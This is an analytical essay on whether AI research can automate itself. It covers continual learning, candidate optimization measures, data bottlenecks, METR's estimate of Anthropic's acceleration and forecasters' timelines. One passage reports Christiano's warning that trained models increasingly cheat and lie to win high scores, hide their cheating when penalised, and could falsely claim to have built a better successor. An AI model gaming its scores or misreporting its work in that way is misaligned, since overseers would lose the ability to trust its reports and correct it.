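OpenAI's own research staff provide a partial test of whether slow adoption is the main obstacle. They know the models as well as anyone, build their own tools, and would not have to wait for a purchasing department if agents could do their work unaided. Slow adoption therefore cannot explain why, in October, agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

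Adoption took time even at OpenAI. At list prices, the median researcher there used a little over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Better models account for some of that increase, but researchers also had to learn to run several agents at once. An accountancy firm starts with less enthusiasm, older software and no one on staff who can build the missing tools. If OpenAI's researchers needed most of a year to change how they work, other firms will probably need longer, even for tasks that today's models can do.

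## Whether AI research can be automated without continual learning

Slow adoption in other industries would not delay the research loop, which AI companies run with their own staff on their own computers. But the loop could stall if AI research requires the kind of learning on the job that today's models lack. Patel has taken both sides of this question. In December 2025, he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. In November 2026, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

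In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still considers AI worse than people at almost everything, and notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. However, he has changed his view of AI research, and now thinks models can master it because a program can check the results, as it could in the parts of mathematics they have mastered.

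### Research that resembles mathematics

Two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei why language models, which know so much about many fields, never combined that knowledge to make a discovery. By late 2026, models were doing this in mathematics on a large scale. In an essay that Patel quotes, Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that models had therefore solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so one idea like group theory matters more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want a training recipe that works better, and deep learning has needed little new theory in 15 years.

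Greenblatt had made much the same case in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. A mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is, but a researcher who wants to reach a given loss twice as fast can see when a method gets halfway there. Improvements in machine learning also tend to stack, so four changes that each make training 20% more efficient would together make it about twice as efficient (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

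Companies can therefore turn small pieces of research into practice environments. A model might have to train something the size of GPT-2 on eight chips, or find a bug deliberately hidden in a training recipe. Greenblatt expects skill at such tasks to carry over fairly well to full-scale research.

Patel uses the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of how long a good idea can go unnoticed. Sholto Douglas thinks that people could have invented it in 2015, two years before they did, because many researchers already knew about attention, its main component. This makes the discovery look easier than it was, because someone searching in 2015 would have had to pick this idea out of many that looked just as promising, and testing each one took chips.

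Patel raised a similar doubt with Greenblatt by asking why the many researchers who tried to build reasoning models in 2022 took so long. Greenblatt answered that they wrote bugs, had too little computing power to make up for their mistakes, and lacked detailed intuition about which settings would work. He thinks AIs doing research lack the same intuition, and that this matters more than any shortage of deep insight.

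### Loss on unseen text

Automated researchers need measures to optimize, and Patel named four in reply to his critics. A good measure must track general ability, and its score must not rise without a real improvement.

One is the loss on text that the model did not see in training, which is the average of the −log p penalty from pretraining. Jakub Pachocki made the case for this measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes the company's own figures. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model. Nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, but Pachocki argues that lowering the loss has kept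 producing new abilities.

The loss leaves out most of what happens after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
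|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A research loop that optimized only for loss would have chosen GPT-4.5 over o3 and skipped reasoning models altogether. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later.

Kaplan also warns that developers could game the loss once it became a target. Even a small leak of test text into the training data would distort it. If the model perfectly memorised 5% of the test text, a true loss of 0.80 would be measured as 0.76. OpenAI tests on held-out code from its own codebase, which makes a leak less likely. But training on more code of the same kind could lower the loss without making the model better at anything else.

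This makes the newest figures hard to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

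### Games, old physics and open problems

Patel's second measure is how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. This comes closer to what he found lacking in the models of 2025, because it measures learning. Developers can inflate scores by training models on similar games, as they may have done with ARC-AGI, and the measure may be a poor guide to general ability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027, but that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These forecasts imply that AI can become skilled at games more than a decade before it becomes as skilled at jobs.

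A variant of this test would suit research on continual learning. Patel described to Greenblatt an environment in which a model has to build, by any method, another model that keeps improving as it plays the same game repeatedly. Epoch AI's board game already provides a clear score for this kind of improvement. At least part of continual learning is therefore a checkable research problem, and AI researchers that cannot learn on the job could still see from the score whether a change had helped. This considerably weakens Patel's argument of December 2025.

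Patel's third measure is how fast an AI that has read only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Success would be convincing if no later text had slipped into the training data. Keeping it out would take care, because modern editions of old books come with introductions and notes. But the test is too hard to guide research. Albert Einstein's theory of 1915 relied on a geometry that Bernhard Riemann developed in the 1850s, and far too little text survives from before 1700 to train a strong model. Every version of the AI would fail, so researchers couldn't tell which was better. A cut-off of 1900 would be fairer, but there are few discoveries of this size to test an AI on.

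Open mathematical problems, the last of Patel's measures, are the hardest to game, because nobody has the answers and a proof checker can accept or reject each attempt. The number solved still depends on which problems people choose and how much computing power they spend. Each solved problem also drops off the list, so next year's models face a different and probably harder test. The measure also covers only work where the model can check every attempt.

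A company could use several measures at once. GPT-4.5 looked better than o3 on loss, but o3 was far better at solving problems, so researchers who tracked both measures would have noticed the value of reasoning models.

Using several measures does not remove the incentive to cheat, though. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who co-invented the technique of training models on human feedback, expects AI to automate AI research as it has automated mathematics. But he warns that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. An automated researcher that cheats could claim to have built a better successor when it had not.

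### Who defines the measure

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, objected that someone has to define a measure before anyone can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of making AGI lies in "converting fuzzy concepts to formalized objects you can climb without gaming", and that Patel avoided this problem by saying AI would automate the data too.

Patel replied that good measures already exist and that methods that do best on one tend to do best on others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be very good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many fields.

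These examples show that a measure can be useful without resembling the final goal. But they are two of the field's greatest successes, and people have forgotten most methods that helped only with translation. Somebody also had to see that the transformer mattered beyond translation. Models are still weak at this sort of judgement, since the best barely beat chance at choosing the research proposals that experts prefer.

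### What better data consists of

Wu's point about data led Patel to bring up a study he had run with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. The study, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), was much the same test that Millidge had proposed. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

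Patel thinks this result favours the research loop. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which requires expertise only in machine learning. An AI that mastered machine learning could do the same. Five months earlier, Patel had thought that models needed "mind-stretching amounts" of example work by human experts in every field.

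The study covers less than that conclusion does. It looks only at pretraining, whereas most of the experts' work goes into later training. Its largest runs also used only 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and some methods help only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han may therefore have underestimated how much better recipes contribute. The same effect could mislead AI researchers who rely on small experiments, though Davidson, who works at Forethought, thinks it would slow an explosion only slightly.

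The study also partly supports Wu. Patel and Han trained their models on different data, so they could not compare them by loss and had to choose a set of benchmarks. Loss, the cleanest of Patel's four measures, could not be used to measure improvements in training data, which turned out to matter most.

### Whether a shortage of data would stop the loop

Later training depends much more on experts. Patel pressed Greenblatt on this in August, citing a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data, and that removing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said environments had improved mostly because researchers learned which ones to build, and that AI did much of the building.

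Patel compared data to oil, which makes up about 1.5% of economic output, though the economy would stop without it. He is right that an input can be essential even when it accounts for a small share of spending. But Greenblatt's claim was about having somewhat less expert data, and the share of spending is relevant to that. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, buying slightly more of an input that takes a twentieth of the money should add little.

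Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, sees a tighter limit. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that human expertise heavily limits the production of environments. To train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, his company needs expert attackers, who are scarce. According to OpenAI's own figures, its agents still needed help with most environment-building tasks, which suggests that AI cannot yet take over this work.

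Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, told Transformer that a lack of data would slow even the first stage, in which AI learns to do AI research. Skills such as designing experiments or running a huge computer cluster take experience, and much of what researchers know is not written down. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail.

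Davidson expects money and better algorithms to overcome the shortage. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models use, so a far more efficient way of learning must be possible.

A shortage of data probably matters less in AI research than in any other field, because AI companies already hold the code, settings and results of almost every experiment they have run. Reed is right that these records leave out much of what experienced researchers know. But a company can also create new research data by running more experiments, which a law firm cannot do with trials.

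### Superintelligence in a sealed data centre

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that companies may automate AI research but argues that this would not soon produce general superintelligence. Reed thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most jobs no record of the practice exists. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a company or negotiating with an enemy, but no record of the steps people took. Training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning does not help without a record to learn from.

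Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because a simulator would have to know what customers and rivals want, and they reveal this only by acting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and Khurram Javed similarly argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that an agent has to keep learning from the world because the world is much more complex than any simulator.

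Scores could also rise while real ability fell. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. Suppose an old model passes 60% of the tasks and maintainers would accept 50% of its passing solutions, while a new model passes 70% and maintainers would accept 40%. The share of tasks with a solution maintainers would accept falls from 30% to 28%, even though the score rises.

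Reed extends this to continual learning. He doubts that AI researchers without a varied set of real problems could tell which of two learning methods was better. If he is right, the loop could not invent the continual learning its models lack.

Greenblatt would build a huge variety of environments in which the model has to work out its situation, learn quickly from feedback and manage limited resources. He expects that a model that did well in all of them would also learn an engineer's job at TSMC while doing it. Davidson thinks a small sample of real tasks would then be enough to confirm that the method works.

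Reed's argument is most convincing for a company cut off from real-world use, which no leading company is. People in many trades use OpenAI's and Anthropic's products every day, so both companies could test a learning method on real work with willing customers, much as Cursor does with its coding model. Part of the research loop would then move only as fast as customers gave feedback, but researchers would have evidence of whether the method worked.

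A reader of Patel's December essay suggested that a company's agents could also learn collectively, by taking over the work of finding missing skills and training the next model in them. The agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it, so the group might still learn faster than a person. The reader added that this would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send each copy into a different war.

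Finally, Greenblatt replies that the loop may not need to produce every ability. AI that was excellent at designing chips, robots and factories could transform the world even if it was poor at politics. That would bring some of the consequences people fear from superintelligence, though not the general ability that Good had in mind.

### How much a researcher has to remember

Lasting memory may matter less to AI research than Patel's December argument suggests. That argument assumed that research requires the kind of learning people do at work. While people supervise the work, they can supply the memory. A researcher remembers why the team gave up on a method two years ago, and the model writes the code. A fully automated loop could not rely on a person's memory, but much of what it needed would exist in writing. A record of 1,000 experiments, at 500 tokens each, would take 500,000 tokens,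 or half of a one-million-token context window.

Greenblatt roughly estimates that in an hour, the best models can come to understand a large codebase about as well as a person does after a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, perhaps matched a person who had spent a day with it. No model yet matches someone who has worked on the code for two years. But if a model can regain weeks of knowledge in an hour, forgetting it overnight does little harm.

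Over two years, a person also gains judgement from many failed experiments, which notes capture poorly. A company can get some of this judgement into the weights without continual learning, because it trains new models every few months anyway. Greenblatt suggests turning experiments that worked into RL environments for the next round of training. Each model would then learn from its predecessors' research, even though none of them learned while working. A lesson that a person might learn in a day would take months to reach the models, but every copy would then have it.

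Research taste is harder to pass on in this way, because training needs a signal of which choices were good. *Quickly, There’s No Time* describes taste as the main reason people are still needed, since they have better ideas. The agents in the shadow evaluations misjudged the relevant criticism even with it in front of them, so a longer memory would not have helped.

### One project from start to finish

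Suppose a company wants its model to learn a customer's procedures from a week of work and remember them a month later, without getting worse at anything else. The durations below are invented, but the order of the steps is realistic.

| Step | Weeks for a human team | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read earlier work and the company's past experiments | 2 | Written records |
| Choose an approach | 1 | Taste |
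| Define a score for "learned and kept" | 2 | Taste and examples of real work |
| Write the code and the tests | 5 | Nothing beyond checkable skills |
| Run and adjust small experiments | 6 | Notes and some taste |
| Plan and carry out one large training run | 3 | Taste and memory of earlier large runs |
| Try the result with customers | 5 | Outside data |

Only the large run depends much on lasting memory. Greenblatt considers decisions about large experiments the hardest part of AI research to check, because a company gets few attempts and each mistake is expensive. His example of a run that went wrong is GPT-4.5, which he says people at OpenAI considered a disappointment. But because a company does so few large runs, it can keep very long notes on each. It can also train smaller models more often, which gives its researchers more practice. Greenblatt thinks companies already do this, and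 that it helps explain why the best models' price per token has stayed roughly flat since GPT-4.

The customer trial takes five weeks however clever the researchers are, because it needs a week of work and a month of waiting. The large run takes three weeks of computing. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would shrink from 24 weeks to 8. If the company also replaced the trial with a test on records of past work, the project would take three weeks, which is eight times as fast as the original. Reed's objection would then apply, because the result would be only as good as the records.

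Taste affects the short, early steps of a project, where a mistake can waste all the work that follows. If people still chose the approach and defined the score, the project would take eleven weeks instead of eight, which is still less than half the original time. To automate those steps too, the company would need models that can tell promising ideas from dull ones before seeing results. They might learn this from practice on thousands of small projects with quick feedback. Today's models already choose experiments well when somebody else has set the problem.

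## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies already use their models heavily in research. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether new models improve faster as a result, because the best evidence is in the companies' own records. METR published the fullest independent review of such records, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

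### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic declined a few requests that it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

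METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Even with full access, METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

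Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

### How METR measured the trend

The main public evidence is the rise in AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark score. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date most employees got access.

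The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions used to combine many benchmark results into one number. Such an index has to estimate how hard the tasks are. A rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark is a small gain in ability if the last tasks are only a little harder than the rest, and a large one if they are far harder. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

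Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, make that harder to believe because their scores stay on the steeper line. The newest data raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published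 with Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Whether the baseline was slow

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this a specific objection in a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and Epoch AI also attributes the acceleration to those models. But only OpenAI's scores sped up then. Anthropic's sped up similarly about a year later and have since risen along a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 were too weak to help much. Anthropic may have got its gains from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did.

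This is a good objection, and the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit it, since part of the industry had already sped up before October 2025. METR partly agrees, because it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept the pace up since then. METR saw how much computing power Anthropic used for RL, so it should have noticed if a surge in RL were still the main cause, though outsiders can't check this.

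### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR first considered computing power as an explanation. If a company's training runs grow by the same factor every year, its scores tend to rise along a straight line, so a steeper line could mean the runs have started growing faster. This was a reasonable suspicion because Mythos seemed to belong to a larger class of model than its predecessors. METR had Anthropic's figures for training computation in each area and says it is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the acceleration.

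That leaves better algorithms and data, and the people and AI systems that find them. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR guesses about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would now be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

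The reasons for the 80% guess are mostly redacted, so it is the part of the assessment that the public can check least. It is also the most important part for the research loop.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. According to McCandlish, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and Brinsa adds that staff described early examples in some parts of training.

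### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they were without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

Even an accurate answer would not mean that Anthropic's models improve 12 times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how large the gain to researchers would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

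A model's ability depends on both training computation and algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress, and computation still grows at its old pace. For total progress to double, algorithms would have to contribute 1.5 times the old total instead of 0.5, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply more chips. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, improving algorithms three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range then becomes fourfold to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help, which Cotra guesses is now around tenfold.

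By the same arithmetic, twelve times the labour would improve algorithms about 3.5 times as fast (√12) and make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, overall progress would be only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers would spend much of the time they saved waiting for experiments. Both figures ignore that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but they are only weak evidence for it, because they would also be compatible with a much smaller speed-up.

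People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In an early-2025 METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, but the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

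A better method would be to compare people who use different models on the same task. METR piloted this in November, randomly assigning participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and giving each person eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster.

### What eight times as much code implies

In a July research note, Thomas Kwa estimates the acceleration without using self-reports. He starts from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic measured in the second quarter of 2026, and treats a researcher's output as the product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. If the two matter equally and only the code increases, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

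The equal weighting is a guess, but the answer hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because researchers who choose their time sensibly adjust how they split it to the value of extra code. The table shows the results of Kwa's equations for three cases, assuming researchers spent half their time coding before AI.

| Code and other work | Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
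|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly need each other | 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| In between | 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| Partly replace each other | 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The weak point is that eight times as many lines may not contain eight times as much useful code. AI tends to write longer code for the same function. If its code is 1.8 times as long, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the gain falls to 2.1. Staff may also be building things that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's METR colleagues suggested that dividing by 1.5 for verbosity and by a further two for code of very low value would leave only about 2.5 times as much real code, which would put the gain at around 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5.

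By Cotra's arithmetic, even the 2.8 in the table would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3, the lower end of METR's range. But Kwa counted only the help from coding agents, and the figures come from the spring, before Anthropic had the models its staff were using in October.

### Anthropic's own account

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also includes warnings about it. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In March, the median estimate from 130 staff members was that Mythos Preview quadrupled output, but Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

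Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also reviewed the bugs behind earlier failures of its chat site and found that a Claude-based code checker would have stopped roughly one in three before release. In a recurring test, models try to make training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. An experienced person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

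The optimization test sets a clear goal and measures the result in seconds, so it shows how well AI can do the part of the work that is easiest to check. Anthropic's account agrees with METR's that, in the rest of the work, people still choose which problems are worth solving. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that some people at Anthropic see human review as a growing bottleneck. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, which it called "not inevitable".

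The company has been less clear about how close it is to a doubled pace. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, described this as more likely too high than too low, and added that the total might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

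The difference matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. But if Anthropic's pace from 2024 to 2025, the baseline for METR's twofold estimate, was unusually slow, progress could fall short of twice the fastest earlier rate even if METR's estimate is correct. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

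### Whether discoveries have sped up in public

If AI were speeding up all kinds of research, public records should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in pace around January 2026 in security, mathematics and algorithms.

The change was clearest in security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the count went from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, partly because attacks can come months or years after disclosure.

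METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. The autumn's proofs have since made the case for acceleration much stronger.

The results for algorithms are the most surprising, because work on algorithms is the closest public equivalent to AI research. METR followed seven long-running series, including the NanoGPT training contest, the chess program Stockfish and commercial planning and scheduling software, and none showed a clear change of pace. AI had made five contributions to NanoGPT by then, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. Stockfish was still gaining around 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013.

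METR suggests several explanations. People have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities with AI, and far less on chess programs. Some kinds of discovery may suit models better than others. AI companies may be making algorithmic discoveries at a growing rate without publishing them, while limiting outsiders' use of the same models. Anthropic, for instance, limited the help its Fable 5 model gives with building training systems for frontier models. The AI agents that collected the data may also have made mistakes that METR missed.

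The secrecy explanation would reconcile the public record with METR's findings inside Anthropic. It can't fully explain the difference, though, because anyone can enter the NanoGPT contest, and entrants in 2026 used much better models than the year before. Small contests with years of human effort behind them may have few easy gains left, whereas a company's own code, which changes every few months, has plenty.

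### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

No outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google, and the companies' own statements mostly describe single improvements. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, had sped up a central operation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The operation must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time. Tripling the efficiency of training would take about 110 gains of 1%.

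OpenAI reported a larger gain. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses upcoming tokens so the main model can produce text faster. The speculator made token generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

METR gives AI more credit for Anthropic's speed-up than OpenAI gives automation for the recent steep fall in its pretraining loss. The two companies may differ, but the measures also differ, since the loss covers only pretraining and AECI covers finished models.

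### What a doubled rate means for the research loop

A twofold speed-up doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because staff and chips were growing throughout the period that METR studied.

A short calculation shows how the doubled rate and the strength of the loop are related. Let b be the rate at which algorithms would improve from growth in staff and chips alone, and suppose that AI feeds back a fraction f of whatever progress occurs. The total rate g is then b + f·g, so

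g = b / (1 − f)

At f = 0.5, algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without the feedback. As f approaches 1, the condition for a self-sustaining loop, the rate grows without limit.

If overall progress is now twice as fast and computation contributes as much as before, algorithms are improving about three times as fast, which gives an f of about 0.67. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, give about 0.38 and 0.8, and all three values are below 1. This calculation assumes AI caused all of the acceleration, so the true values would be lower if METR is right about the other causes.

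But this holds only if the pace has settled. A loop with f above 1 would also pass through a doubled rate as it accelerated, and a year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether the pace has settled or is still rising. There are some hints that it is still rising. The estimate rose when METR added the newest models, and METR warns that it may be underestimating the speed-up because some growth rates have recently increased again. f would also rise as AI took over more of the work that people still do.

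METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

AECI also mostly measures tasks that a program can score. METR says AECI may therefore overstate the acceleration, but adds that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast at mathematics and coding, but with a much smaller speedup at running a project or learning a customer's business. If the work still left to people depends on these slower-improving abilities, f could stop rising well before it reaches 1.

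## Forecasts and how much they depend on continual learning

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, some of them by years. The forecasts need careful comparison because people use similar words for quite different events.

### What each forecaster predicts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. With an Automated Coder, the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats the best people at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that SAR will likely arrive in 2027,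 assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The SAR milestone compares AI with people who have no AI, so a company could reach it and still get more done with people and AI working together. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved. That would count even if a team of people and AI could have built a better successor sooner, so Clark's milestone could come before or after SAR.

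Clark argues mostly from AI's progress on the engineering side of research. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, and the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models, the best agents scored 25–28% last spring, compared with 51% for human researchers. Clark thinks that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but that the field mostly advances when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it.

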